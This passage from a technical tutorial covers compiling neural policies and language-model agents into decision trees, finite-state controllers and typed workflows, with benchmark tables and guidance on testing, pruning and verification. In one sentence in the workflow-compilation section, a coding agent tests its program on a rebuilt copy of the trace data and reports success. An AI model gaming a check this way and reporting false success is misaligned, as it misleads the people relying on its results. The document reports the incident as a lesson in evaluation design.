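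Orfanos and Lelis convert a small ReLU policy network into a program of if-statements and linear formulas, without needing a grid. They train the policy with a large critic network, which they don't convert. On several control problems, the programs did at least as well as those found by program-search methods, and often much better. People can read the program only if the policy network is very small, since even ten neurons can produce 1,024 on/off patterns.

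## Policies that depend on history: state machines and agent workflows

The trees and tables so far pick an action from the current observation alone, which isn't always enough. The 30-cell gear table, for instance, couldn't limit how often the car shifts.

As a smaller example, suppose a shuttle on a straight track collects parcels at the left end and delivers them at the right end. Its only sensor reads "left end", "middle" or "right end". In the middle, the shuttle should go right if it is carrying a parcel and left if it isn't, but the reading is the same in both cases. A decision tree has to give one action for "middle", so the shuttle never gets back to one of the ends. A larger tree doesn't help, because the input doesn't include whether the shuttle is carrying a parcel.

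If the shuttle chose a direction at random at each step in the middle, and the ends were 20 steps apart, a trip would take 400 steps on average instead of 20. Giving the tree the last five readings fails as soon as all five are "middle". Giving it the shuttle's previous action, which is a simple form of memory, works because the shuttle should keep going the same way while it is in the middle.

### Finite-state controllers

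A finite-state controller makes the memory explicit. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four parts:

- N, a finite set of memory nodes
- n₀, the node in which the controller starts
- δ(n, z), the action for node n and observation z, or a probability for each action
- η(n, z), the next node, or a probability for each node

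The shuttle needs two nodes, "empty" and "loaded":

| Memory node | Reading | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Left end | Load and move right | Loaded |
| Empty | Middle | Move left | Empty |
| Empty | Right end | Move left | Empty |
| Loaded | Left end | Move right | Loaded |
| Loaded | Middle | Move right | Loaded |
| Loaded | Right end | Unload and move left | Empty |

A controller of this kind is a Mealy machine, in which the action depends on both the node and the observation. Mealy machines tend to need fewer nodes than Moore machines, in which each node has one fixed action, so an observation can affect the action only by changing the node.

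The usual mathematical setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an environment whose true state is hidden from the policy. If the model is known, one can calculate a finite-state controller's return exactly. The model and the controller together give the probability of moving from any pair of environment state and memory node to any other pair. The return is found by solving a system of linear equations, one per pair, so 1,000 states and three nodes give at most 3,000 equations.

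This doesn't work for a recurrent neural network, the usual kind of learned policy with memory. At each step, the network receives the observation and a list of numbers it produced at the previous step. Those numbers can take infinitely many values, so researchers can't list the pairs and have to estimate the return by simulation.

### Extracting a controller from a recurrent network

Researchers began extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) applied the idea to policies for six Atari games. They trained small networks to compress the policy's memory and input into a few discrete values, inserted these networks into the policy, extracted a Moore machine, and shrank it with a standard algorithm. The machines showed that some policies hardly used their memory.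 *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes a version in which each unit of the compressed memory is −1, 0 or 1, so ten units allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 memory states.

Hudák and colleagues' system, Lexpop, avoids this growth. It works in four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network with PPO in a fast simulator of a known POMDP.
2. Run the network for about a million steps and record its observations and actions.
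3. Fit a finite-state controller to the recordings.
4. Calculate the controller's exact return with the Storm model checker.

They tried two methods for the third step. One is Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges the recorded histories in a large tree and merges two points when the network behaves statistically the same after both. The merged points become the memory nodes, and their number depends on the data.

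The other method, which is new, trains a second network to imitate the first while using only k memory nodes, where the researcher chooses k. Gradient training needs smooth changes, and a jump between nodes isn't smooth, so during training the memory is a blend of nodes that gradually concentrates on one. Afterwards, the researchers run this network once for every combination of node and observation and store the results, much as one can tabulate an ordinary network with rounded inputs. The stored controller therefore has an answer even for combinations that never came up in the recordings.

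The table compares this method, with three memory nodes, to SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for a controller using the POMDP model. Each had about half an hour per problem. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows give the probability of reaching a goal.

| Problem | States | SAYNT | Recurrent network (simulated) | Extracted controller (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
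| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers performed almost as well as their networks and beat SAYNT on the five largest problems. On rocks-16 they did much worse than SAYNT because the network had learned a poor policy before extraction.

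The controller for evade-n17 has only three memory nodes, but it can have up to 474,000 combinations of node and observation, because evade-n17 has about 158,000 possible observations. Someone who wants to read it would first have to compress those entries, for example into the trees for finite-memory policies described in the section on target representations.

Extraction did badly on avoid-large, a harder problem made up of 7,056 environments that look alike but behave differently. The controller has to do well in the worst of them, so its memory must help it work out both where it is and which environment it is in. As training improved the network, the extracted controller fell further behind. Hudák and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the original without the restriction to discrete nodes, and it matched the original. The loss therefore came from limiting the memory to ten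 nodes rather than from the imitation.

Even so, the controller's average worst-case score on avoid-large was −171, compared with −228 for RFPG, an existing method for such families of environments. The choice of extraction method also matters more on these problems. On one with moving obstacles, controllers extracted with Alergia averaged −159, while those extracted with the new method averaged −87.

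### Agents that repeat the same task

Language-model agents also act on their history. An agent that manages someone's calendar chooses each step based on a context containing the request and all its earlier steps and results. When the same kind of request comes in the next day, the agent works everything out again, repeating the cost of every model call.

Several systems from 2026 compile such repeated work into a program or state machine. They compile recorded or specified behaviour on one narrow task. None of them converts the language model itself, and the result is useless for any other task. (Proposals to convert whole models come up in the section on how far the strategy reaches.) When the starting point is a set of recordings, the process is roughly as follows:

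1. Record runs in which the agent succeeded. Each recording is a trace.
2. Remove whatever was accidental, such as failed attempts and looking up documentation.
3. Find the steps whose output follows from the request and earlier results, and write them as code.
4. Keep a model call only where a step needs a choice or free text.
5. Test the program, and add a rule for returning control to the agent.

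#### Separating the procedure from the accidents

Accidental steps are hard to remove from a trace because they can look like necessary ones. If a trace contains seven searches in a row, the agent may have been retrying a failed search, or it may have needed seven different songs. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing the arguments of the calls. Small variations that end in a successful call suggest retries, while seven distinct song titles suggest a loop that the program must keep. A page number that goes up by one each time is a loop over pages.

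The order of the steps is also misleading, because an agent often does unrelated things one after the other. El Yadouni and Li count step B as dependent on step A only if B uses a value that must have come from A. An automated version of this rule found 94% of 15,775 known dependencies between travel-planning steps, and 93% of the dependencies it reported were real. The assumption that each step depends on the previous one was right only 58% of the time.

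In one example, an agent made 34 calls to fulfil three requests for money through a payment app, about half of them only to look up how the app works. The compiled version needed 11 calls.

A trace shows which route the agent took, but not whether another would have worked. In two of the three payment runs, the agent found the recipient in the payment app's friend list, and in the third it used the phone's contacts. El Yadouni and Li at first concluded that the program needed both routes. When they ran each route separately, they found that the phone's contacts were enough for all three runs.

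### Code, choices and free text

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, turn traces into a graph with three types of nodes:

- **EXECUTE** runs code, for example to call an app or calculate a time. It never calls a model.
- **DECIDE** asks a model one question with a limited set of answers, such as which of the listed alarms the user means. Any label outside the set causes an error.
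- **GENERATE** asks a model for free text or another value that nobody can list in advance.

The program that runs the graph chooses the next node by fixed rules, and generated text can never determine the route. An auditor can therefore see every possible route, and how many model calls each one needs, before anything runs.

A coding agent writes the graph. It receives the traces, a description of the format and a test environment, but no description of the task. In one early attempt, the agent rebuilt the list of musicians it had seen in the traces, ran its program on that copy and reported success, so the instructions now require every program to work on the real system.

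García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. They compiled workflows for three kinds of request from 46 traces and tried them on 30 new cases, ten of each kind. The workflows solved all 30 and the agent solved 29. The median workflow run cost $0.000023, 98 times less than the agent's $0.002276, and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

| Request | Model calls per compiled run | Cost of a compiled run | Cost of an agent run | Cost of traces and compiling | Runs to break even |
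|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all artists of a genre with enough followers | 1 | $0.000023 | $0.002247 | $0.110 | 50 |
| Move one alarm and switch off the rest | 2 | $0.000034 | $0.001573 | $0.063 | 41 |
| Remove songs released before or after a year | 0 | $0 | $0.004111 | $0.126 | 31 |

The last column is the up-front cost divided by the saving per run, as in the first section. For the artists that is 0.110 / (0.002247 − 0.000023), or about 50 runs. A request that comes up only a few times is cheaper to leave to the agent.

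The song request needs no model because code can extract the year and the comparison from the sentence. But code can't in general identify a word as a genre, so the artist workflow first looks up which genres exist and then has a model pick one. None of the three final workflows contains a GENERATE node.

Nearly all of the saving comes from no longer running the agent step by step. When the researchers used a large general model instead of a small specialised one for the remaining decisions, each run cost seven times as much, but still only a twentieth of what the agent cost.

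The new cases used different data from the traces (other users, alarms and songs), but every wording of the request had already appeared in at least one trace. Even with 30 successes out of 30, the true success rate could be as low as 90%.

The number of traces also matters. With only one, the alarm workflow solved four of the ten new cases and the song workflow solved two, because you can't tell from a single trace which details change from request to request. With three, both workflows solved all ten. The number needed depends on how much the requests vary, so three won't be enough for every task.

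### Keeping the model inside each state

Compiling can also make an agent more reliable while leaving most of the reasoning to the model. Agents often receive a written procedure, or skill, and then skip one of its steps. If an agent has a 2% chance of departing from the procedure at each step, it has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of doing so at least once in 30 steps.

*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) converts a written skill into a state machine. In each state, either a model does one piece of work or gives a verdict, or a tool runs. The model receives only the instructions and data for that state. The machine stores the result and uses fixed conditions to select the next state, so a failed check automatically leads to a revision.

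A language model drafts the state machine from the skill document, and traces then supply missing steps. The compiler accepts a change only if the new machine passes a set of automatic checks and can still replay every trace accepted earlier. One check confirms that no route to a successful ending skips a required step.

The machine for a set of mathematics questions has 12 states and 19 transitions. The model analyses the question and picks an option, and another model call checks whether that option covers the whole conclusion. If it doesn't, the machine returns to the selection step once. It then writes the answer to a file and reads the file back to check that it matches. An ending marked "verified" means only that the file contains the chosen letter, which can still be wrong.

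Across four benchmarks and four models, HEXIS raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points compared with giving the model the skill as text. It did better in 15 of the 16 combinations and tied in the other. More than half of the gain came from the mathematics questions, and without them the average would be about 10 points.

Rewriting the skill more clearly doesn't explain the whole gain. When one of the models received the finished state machine as text and followed the states by itself, its success rate was 16.8 points lower than with HEXIS. On the mathematics questions it scored 33.9%, compared with 44.6% with the original skill and 76.9% with HEXIS.

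Because the model still handles most of the task, the savings are less certain than with García-Carrasco and colleagues' method. One model used 38% to 89% fewer tokens (the word pieces that providers charge for), depending on the benchmark, but a smaller model used more tokens on three of the four benchmarks.

### Compiling from a specification

When a company already knows its procedure, it doesn't need traces. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, have a language model write the program from a specification. They define compiled AI by three conditions:

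1. The model generates the program once, before any real transactions.
2. Ordinary code controls the order of the steps. The program may call a model only for narrow subtasks, in a format fixed beforehand.
3. Every program must pass checks of its security, syntax, execution and accuracy before use.

In one example, a workflow decides whether an insurer should pay for a diabetes and weight-loss drug. A model reads the patient's notes and extracts a few facts, such as the diagnosis and body mass index. If the blood sugar value is implausible, a person reviews the case. Otherwise, code approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and has tried the required alternatives without success. An auditor can check this rule line by line, but a plausible but wrong fact from the model would still lead to a wrong decision.

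Trooskens and colleagues tested the approach on 400 tasks that involve picking a function and filling in its arguments. It completed 384 (96%), and the accuracy check caught the other 16 before use. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the program uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 transactions. That is fewer than García-Carrasco and colleagues' 31 to 50 runs, but the tasks are simpler and the count leaves out the work of writing the specification.

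Their other test used 5,680 scanned invoices. Programs that relied only on text patterns, without calling a model, extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% for a model that read each invoice directly. Programs that called a model for the extraction also reached 80.0%, and they did better than the direct model on the individual items of each invoice (80.4% against 74.5%). They usually took less than half as long as the direct model, but occasional retries of up to three minutes made their average time longer.

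### Which steps repeat

*Auto*, a small study by the company RightNow AI, measured how much of an agent's work is regular enough to compile, using 560 recorded steps from four kinds of office task. It ran every input at least twice and counted a step as repeatable if the output was identical each time, character for character. By this measure, 87.1% of the steps were repeatable. Sorting support tickets, extracting fields and routing requests always gave the same result, but only 17.5% of the free-text summaries did. Of the 72 steps that varied, 66 were summaries.

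The company designed these tasks itself and used only 20 to 40 different texts for each, so the 87.1% is weak evidence about agents in general. The contrast between choosing a label and writing text is more likely to hold elsewhere.

Even a repeatable step can be hard to compile. The field extraction gave identical results every time, but the compiler couldn't produce the step's structured output. The model writing candidate programs once generated one that always returned the same answer, and the compiler rejected it after testing it on another recorded input.

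### When to hand back control

A compiled program will eventually receive an input it wasn't built for. It then needs a fallback, a rule that returns control to the original agent or to a person. The simplest fallbacks respond to visible failures. *ActionEngine* (2026) plans a web task as a program and switches to step-by-step reasoning when something goes wrong. HEXIS has a special state for operations that fail or produce unreadable output. In a sample of 280 tasks, only two ended with the model interpreting the full skill again.

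It is harder to notice an unfamiliar input for which the program gives a normal-looking answer. *Auto* handles this with a guard that compares the wording of each new input with the recorded ones, using overlaps between three-letter sequences. If the distance is above a threshold, the original agent answers. The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal calibration, which works roughly like this:

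1. Measure how far each recorded input is from the other recorded inputs.
2. Sort these n distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the share of familiar inputs that may go to the agent unnecessarily.
4. Set the threshold to the distance at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 39 recorded inputs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 36th distance. With α = 0.4 it is the 24th, which makes the guard stricter.

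If new inputs resemble the recorded ones, the guard unnecessarily sends about a fraction α of them to the agent. But α doesn't measure how well the guard catches new kinds of input, which is its purpose. A small α keeps running costs down because the guard rarely calls the agent, and also lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

RightNow AI tested this with a stream of 300 support tickets in which new types of ticket appeared three times. With α = 0.1, the compiled program answered 272 tickets and put 133 of them (48.9%) in the wrong category, including 32 security problems that it labelled as bugs. The errors weren't visible from outside because every ticket received a valid label. With α = 0.4, the program answered 194 tickets and got 55 (28.4%) wrong.

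In both runs, a general-purpose model handled the tickets that the guard rejected. It used labels that the program didn't allow, so with α = 0.4 the compiler did not learn from its answers. In a third run, the original agent handled these tickets instead, and the compiler could update the program as new ones came in. The whole stream cost 6.4 times less than using the agent for every ticket. On inputs recorded earlier, the program agreed with the agent 96.9% of the time, but 53.8% of its answers differed from the intended categories because the agent itself used only three of the six, a mistake that falling back to the agent can't correct.

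The guard's other weakness is that it compares wording rather than meaning. It let most tickets about fraud through because their wording resembled that of earlier tickets about billing.

If a wrong answer costs L, an agent call costs c, and the program's probability of error exceeds the agent's by p, the program should fall back to the agent when p × L > c. If an agent call costs $0.002 and a mistake costs $1, it should do so when p exceeds 0.2%. If the mistake costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.002%. El Yadouni and Li argue for a cautious threshold on similar grounds, because an unnecessary call wastes one ordinary agent run, while a missed one may let the program carry out the wrong procedure. They haven't measured how well their threshold works, although their example program sends payment requests.

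Sometimes the safest choice is not to compile. El Yadouni and Li's compiler produced no program for updating a music playlist because the recordings didn't show whether the agent had added songs or removed them. In another test, they built the payment program from two of the three runs and tried it on the third. When the two runs had used only the friend list and the new recipient wasn't on it, the program stopped without requesting any money.

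For agents that operate apps by tapping and typing, the screen can serve as the guard. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) turns a successful run into a state machine that checks before every action that the screen shows what it should, such as an empty field for a first name. If the screen doesn't match, the agent takes over from there. On a set of web tasks, replaying a run this way was 8.5 to 13 times faster than having the agent do the task again.

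A program can pass all those checks and still fail. One program for adding a contact went through the whole form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the phone. Li therefore runs each new program once from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate test confirms the result. On 15 phone tasks, this raised the number solved on the second attempt by 1.2 on average. Without it, the number fell by 1.4 as faulty programs accumulated. The trial run repeats the task, so it is unsuitable for a program that sends a message or charges a card.

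## Measuring what the conversion lost

Unless a conversion is exact, the compiled policy will sometimes act differently from its source. An engineer needs to know how often this happens, how much it costs and whether it could cause a serious failure. It makes sense to run the cheap tests first:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on held-out states | Agreement on states that the source model visited but that played no part in fitting the tree | States that only the tree gets into |
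| Fidelity on the tree's own states | Agreement in the situations the tree actually meets | How much each disagreement costs |
| Return over many episodes | Average performance | Rare failures, and anything the reward leaves out |
| Losses in critical states | Mistakes where a wrong action is expensive | Critical states that never come up in the test runs |
| Changed conditions | Performance outside the training setting | Changes that nobody thought to try |
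| Search for the worst case | Situations in which the tree fails | Failures that the search doesn't reach |

### Counting disagreements

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses 20,000 held-out examples to measure the fidelity of its trees. With that many independent examples, a result of 98% would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. (States from the same episode resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

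Measuring agreement precisely doesn't help if the states measured aren't the ones the compiled policy reaches. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán converted networks into ordered rule lists and made the lists finer by allowing more thresholds per input. On lunar lander, lists trained only on the network's states agreed with it more often as they became finer, but they still crashed nearly every time, with returns between −467 and −240 against the network's 221. Detecting this failure requires running the compiled policy, recording the states it reaches and comparing its actions there with the network's.

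A fidelity percentage is hard to interpret. Suppose a tree agrees with the network in 98% of the states it visits, and an episode has 200 steps. An average episode then has four disagreements. If the disagreements are independent, about 1.8% of episodes (0.98²⁰⁰) have none. For 90% of episodes to have none, the tree would need to agree with the network in about 99.95% of states.

Four disagreements per episode may do little harm or a lot, depending on the states in which they occur. If each one lowers the score by 0.1 points, as in the first section's example with Q-values of 10 and 9.9, the average episode loses 0.4 points. But if one disagreement in 20 causes a crash, the chance of crashing is 0.1% per step, and about 18% of episodes end in a crash.

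Independence is also a strong assumption. A tree repeats the same mistake whenever the same state recurs, so its mistakes tend to cluster. In an extreme case, it might disagree with the network throughout one episode in 50 and never in the other 49. Its fidelity would still be 98%, but 98% of episodes would have no disagreement at all.

In the VIPER paper's corridor example, the policy that disagrees more earns far more reward, and agreement can be just as misleading for real policies. One of Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole lists, with nine rules, agrees with the network on about 90% of held-out states but scores only about 210 out of 500, compared with the network's 490. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) extracts a tree from a network that switches connections in a small simulated power grid to relieve overloaded lines. The tree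 agreed with the network on only 78.3% of test states but earned 23.3% more reward.

### Return, and where it is lost

Return measures the combined effect of all the disagreements on performance, provided there are enough episodes to average out chance. Starting the network and the tree from the same initial conditions makes the comparison more precise, and Garrido-Merchán did this for 300 episodes per policy on the control tasks. It also helps to compare both with a baseline. The gear-shifting tree kept only about 27% of its network's gain over the existing shift map.

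Two policies can earn the same return and still behave differently in ways that matter, so an engineer has to measure those differences separately. In a small pendulum experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), the network and the tree both earned the maximum return of 1,000, but the tree kept rapidly reversing the force, which can wear out real machinery. The power-grid tree completed one three-week scenario but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

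An average can also hide losses that are concentrated in a few states. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a state's criticality as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes n random actions in a row. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins accounted for 47% of the agent's losses. Fidelity on such states should be reported separately. If all the mistakes of a tree with 98% fidelity fell in the most critical 5% of states, its fidelity there would be only 60%.

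When the environment is small enough to list every state, one can calculate the loss exactly. Garrido-Merchán does this with a counterpart to the formula behind VIPER:

return of network − return of tree = 1/(1 − γ) × sum of d(s) × A(s), over all states s where the two disagree

Here γ is the discount factor and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the network spends in s. A(s) is how much more return the network's action would bring than the tree's if the tree made every later decision. The formula works for any compiled policy, including a rule list.

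Garrido-Merchán applied it to a puzzle with a key, a locked door and 16,944 states, where the rule lists disagreed with the network about 5% of the time. A standard bound, which assumes that every disagreement does the most harm possible, put the maximum loss at about 990. The true difference was 0.073 in favour of the rule lists.

### Changed conditions and deliberate search

A tree can do well in its training environment because it has memorised the layout. In another of Garrido-Merchán's experiments, networks learned to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid. Trees extracted on that grid then ran on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids without retraining. Those that tested absolute positions, such as "column at least 5", scored 0.5 to 0.6 on the original grid and zero on the others. Trees that tested relations between the agent and the objects scored about 0.95 or more on all three, much like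 the network. A rule list with relational tests did equally well on the new grids, although its fidelity on the original grid was only 91%, against 99% for the relational trees.

Checking which inputs a policy relies on can suggest which changes in conditions to test. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their network relied mainly on how heavily the power lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. They warn that the tree may do badly if familiar connections occur with unfamiliar loads.

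Random test runs are a poor way to find rare failures. If a tree completes 300 random episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard testing can create a false sense of safety and that testers should look for failures deliberately. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing. Random testing was competitive on simple tasks, but guided search became more important on complex ones.

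Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, save simulator time by training a model to predict how episodes will unfold. They use it to score many starting configurations, then run the most suspicious ones in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, their best combinations found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest earlier method, depending on the task.

Old failure records can be misleading. When Xu and colleagues reran parking configurations from an agent's training log with the finished agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A network's known failures are good test cases for its tree, but only running the tree on them shows whether it fails too.

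A search may also produce situations that no policy could handle. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a separately trained policy succeeds in the same situation. For a compiled policy, the source network is a natural choice, because if the network succeeds and the tree fails, the conversion is responsible.

Even if a search finds no problems, the cases it didn't try may still contain some. The next section includes a policy that was 98.4% accurate but still broke its requirement.

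### Pruning within a margin

To decide whether a smaller tree is good enough, engineers can borrow a method from medicine. When a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, researchers may only need to show that it isn't much worse. They fix a margin in advance and run a non-inferiority test. For a compiled policy, the condition is:

lower end of the confidence interval for (tree's return − network's return) > −margin

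For example, Garrido-Merchán's finest cart-pole rule lists scored 7.5 points below their networks, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.3 to 1.4 points below. That whole interval is within a margin of 5% of the networks' return, or about 24.5 points, so the lists would pass even though they are measurably worse than the networks. They would fail with a margin of 10 points. Passing this test is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, because a comparison with too few episodes rarely finds a difference even when there is one.

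In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic use a simpler version of the idea to shrink extracted trees:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average return.
4. Accept the cut if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half.
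5. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, then start again.

Step 3 is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. Two settings determine what counts as "high enough". δ limits how much the return can drop at each step, and φ sets a floor for it. Both are fractions of the original tree's return. If the original tree earns 200, with δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, the first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 191, the next cut can lower the return to 181, but no cut can lower it below 160. Without the floor, many small losses could add up to a large one. Ringer and Tokic don't report the values they used.

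They began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten tasks. These are the returns before pruning, with the spread after each average:

| Task | Network | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Lunar lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
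| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

For half-cheetah and the walker, roughly half the return was gone before pruning began. In most tasks, pruning then cost little at first, until a point after which the return dropped sharply. The last cut to the cart-pole tree took it from eight leaves to six with no loss. On acrobot, the return temporarily rose above its starting value. The most detailed results are for lunar lander with continuous actions:

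| Leaves | 1,024 | 654 | 121 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 236.5 | 219.0 | 136.8 | 194.1 | 206.4 | 168.2 | 185.3 |

The final tree has 97% fewer leaves than the original and keeps 78% of its return. The tree with 121 leaves kept only 58%, so the minimum return required to accept a cut seems to have been low. Returns also rise and fall from tree to tree, perhaps partly because of noise, since the spread for these trees was between 90 and 165 points. The acceptance rule compares the measured average with the minimum and makes no allowance for uncertainty, so a harmful cut can pass by chance.

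*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) calculates the performance of a pruned tree exactly and guarantees that the loss is at most a chosen ε, provided there is a complete model of the environment. In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it downhill. An exact tree for the best policy has 33 nodes. Dropping decisions that don't matter, such as those for places the robot never reaches, leaves 21 nodes with no loss. If the chance of success may fall by 0.001, the tree needs only five nodes, which take the robot up to the edge, then right, then down.

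### Choosing a size

A plot of return against size shows how much return each extra node adds. Each candidate tree is a point, with its size on a logarithmic horizontal axis and its return, with a confidence interval, on the vertical axis. Any tree that is larger and worse than another can be discarded. A horizontal line at the network's return minus the margin separates acceptable trees from the rest, and the natural choice is the smallest tree whose whole interval lies above the line. That choice is safer if trees of similar size also do well. On lunar lander, the tree with 32 leaves looks good, with a return of 206.4, but removing one more leaf lowered the return to 168.2.

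The best measure of a policy's size depends on who or what will use it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, rewrote policies as plain step-by-step Python and measured program length and time per decision. A large tree takes a long time to read but runs quickly because each decision follows only one path. Across about 40,000 policies, no form was best on every task. A small network offered the best trade-off on lunar lander, and a tree did on Pong.

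### When the copy beats the original

The power-grid tree lasted the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network wasn't fully trained and still chose partly at random between actions, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They also trained the tree only on states in which a line was close to its limit, so it could fit the decisions that mattered. Testing the network with its most likely action every time could help separate these effects.

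In Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door puzzle, six-rule lists earned higher returns than the fully trained networks in all 15 training runs, by 0.038 on average. The returns are exact, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. Randomness in the networks' choices doesn't explain it either, because the networks did worse when they always took their most likely action. The lists probably did better by smoothing out the networks' isolated mistakes, which a few general rules can't reproduce.

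A tree's high score is more likely to be luck when that tree is the best of many tested. Suppose 20 trees all have a true average return of 200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The highest score will be about 219 on average, or about 225 with 100 trees. Choosing a tree on one set of episodes and reporting its return on another avoids this bias. Kohler and colleagues did this by running each selected policy for 100 new episodes. A pruned tree also needs to be tested on new episodes, because accepting each cut was also a selection.

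### What to report

A report on a compiled policy should state:

- whether the policy will replace the source model or describe it
- how well the source model performs, and whether it chooses actions at random or always takes the most likely one
- the compiled policy's size, the inputs it uses and the kinds of test it can apply to them
- fidelity on held-out states and on the compiled policy's own states, with the number of states and episodes behind each figure
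- the returns of the compiled policy, the source model and a simple baseline from the same starting conditions, with confidence intervals and the worst episodes
- the largest acceptable loss, and whether the engineers set it before testing
- fidelity or lost return in critical states, and the rule for identifying those states
- results for requirements outside the reward, such as limits on switching or overloads
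- the changed conditions in the tests, and the results for each
- the method and length of the search for failures, and which of the failures the source model avoids
- the number of candidate policies, and the final choice's return on new episodes
- any changes made by hand after the conversion

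## Proving properties of the compiled policy

Verification goes beyond testing by proving that a policy behaves as required from every state in a specified region. Such a proof requires the policy, a formal property and, for most properties, a model of the environment.

### The property and the model

A property has to be precise enough for a computer to check. For the cart from the first section, one property could be that x stays between −2 and 2 for 200 steps from any start with x and v between −0.5 and 0.5. This specifies the start states, the forbidden states and the time limit. If the system behaves randomly, the property also specifies a probability. Some tools write these properties in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), where P≤0.01 [◇ collision] means that the probability of ever having a collision is at most 1%.

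The model gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. Only some properties need a model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs. "The robot never chooses to go forward when there is an obstacle directly ahead" concerns a single decision, so the tool only has to analyse the policy. "The robot never hits an obstacle" also depends on where each action takes the robot, so the tool needs a model as well. A proof that uses a model applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. For example, if the model leaves out wind, the proof doesn't cover windy days.

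### From leaves to linear constraints

One simple property of a single decision is robustness to small input errors. When the cart is at x = 0.8 with v = 1.2, the six-leaf tree from the first section pushes left. Three leaves push right, and the table shows how far off the two readings would have to be to reach each one.

| Leaf that pushes right | Change needed in x | Change needed in v | Larger change |
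|---|---|---|---|
| x < −0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| −0.5 ≤ x < 0.5 and v ≤ 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 and v ≤ −1.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.7, so the tree pushes left as long as each reading is off by less than 0.7. Three comparisons are enough to prove this for infinitely many states. The linear-time method by Chen and colleagues works the same way. It gives each leaf a box of inputs, starting with the whole input space at the root and moving one side of the box at each test.

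With slanted splits, a leaf's region still has linear boundaries, although it is no longer a box. A linear program can therefore find the distance by minimising ε subject to every test on the path to the leaf and to |x − 0.8| ≤ ε and |v − 1.2| ≤ ε.

For a property of whole runs, the constraints must also include the model. Suppose that in each time step x changes by 0.1v, and a push changes v by 0.1. The last leaf in the table then becomes this rule:

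if 0.5 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1.5 and vₜ ≤ −1.5, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1vₜ and vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.1

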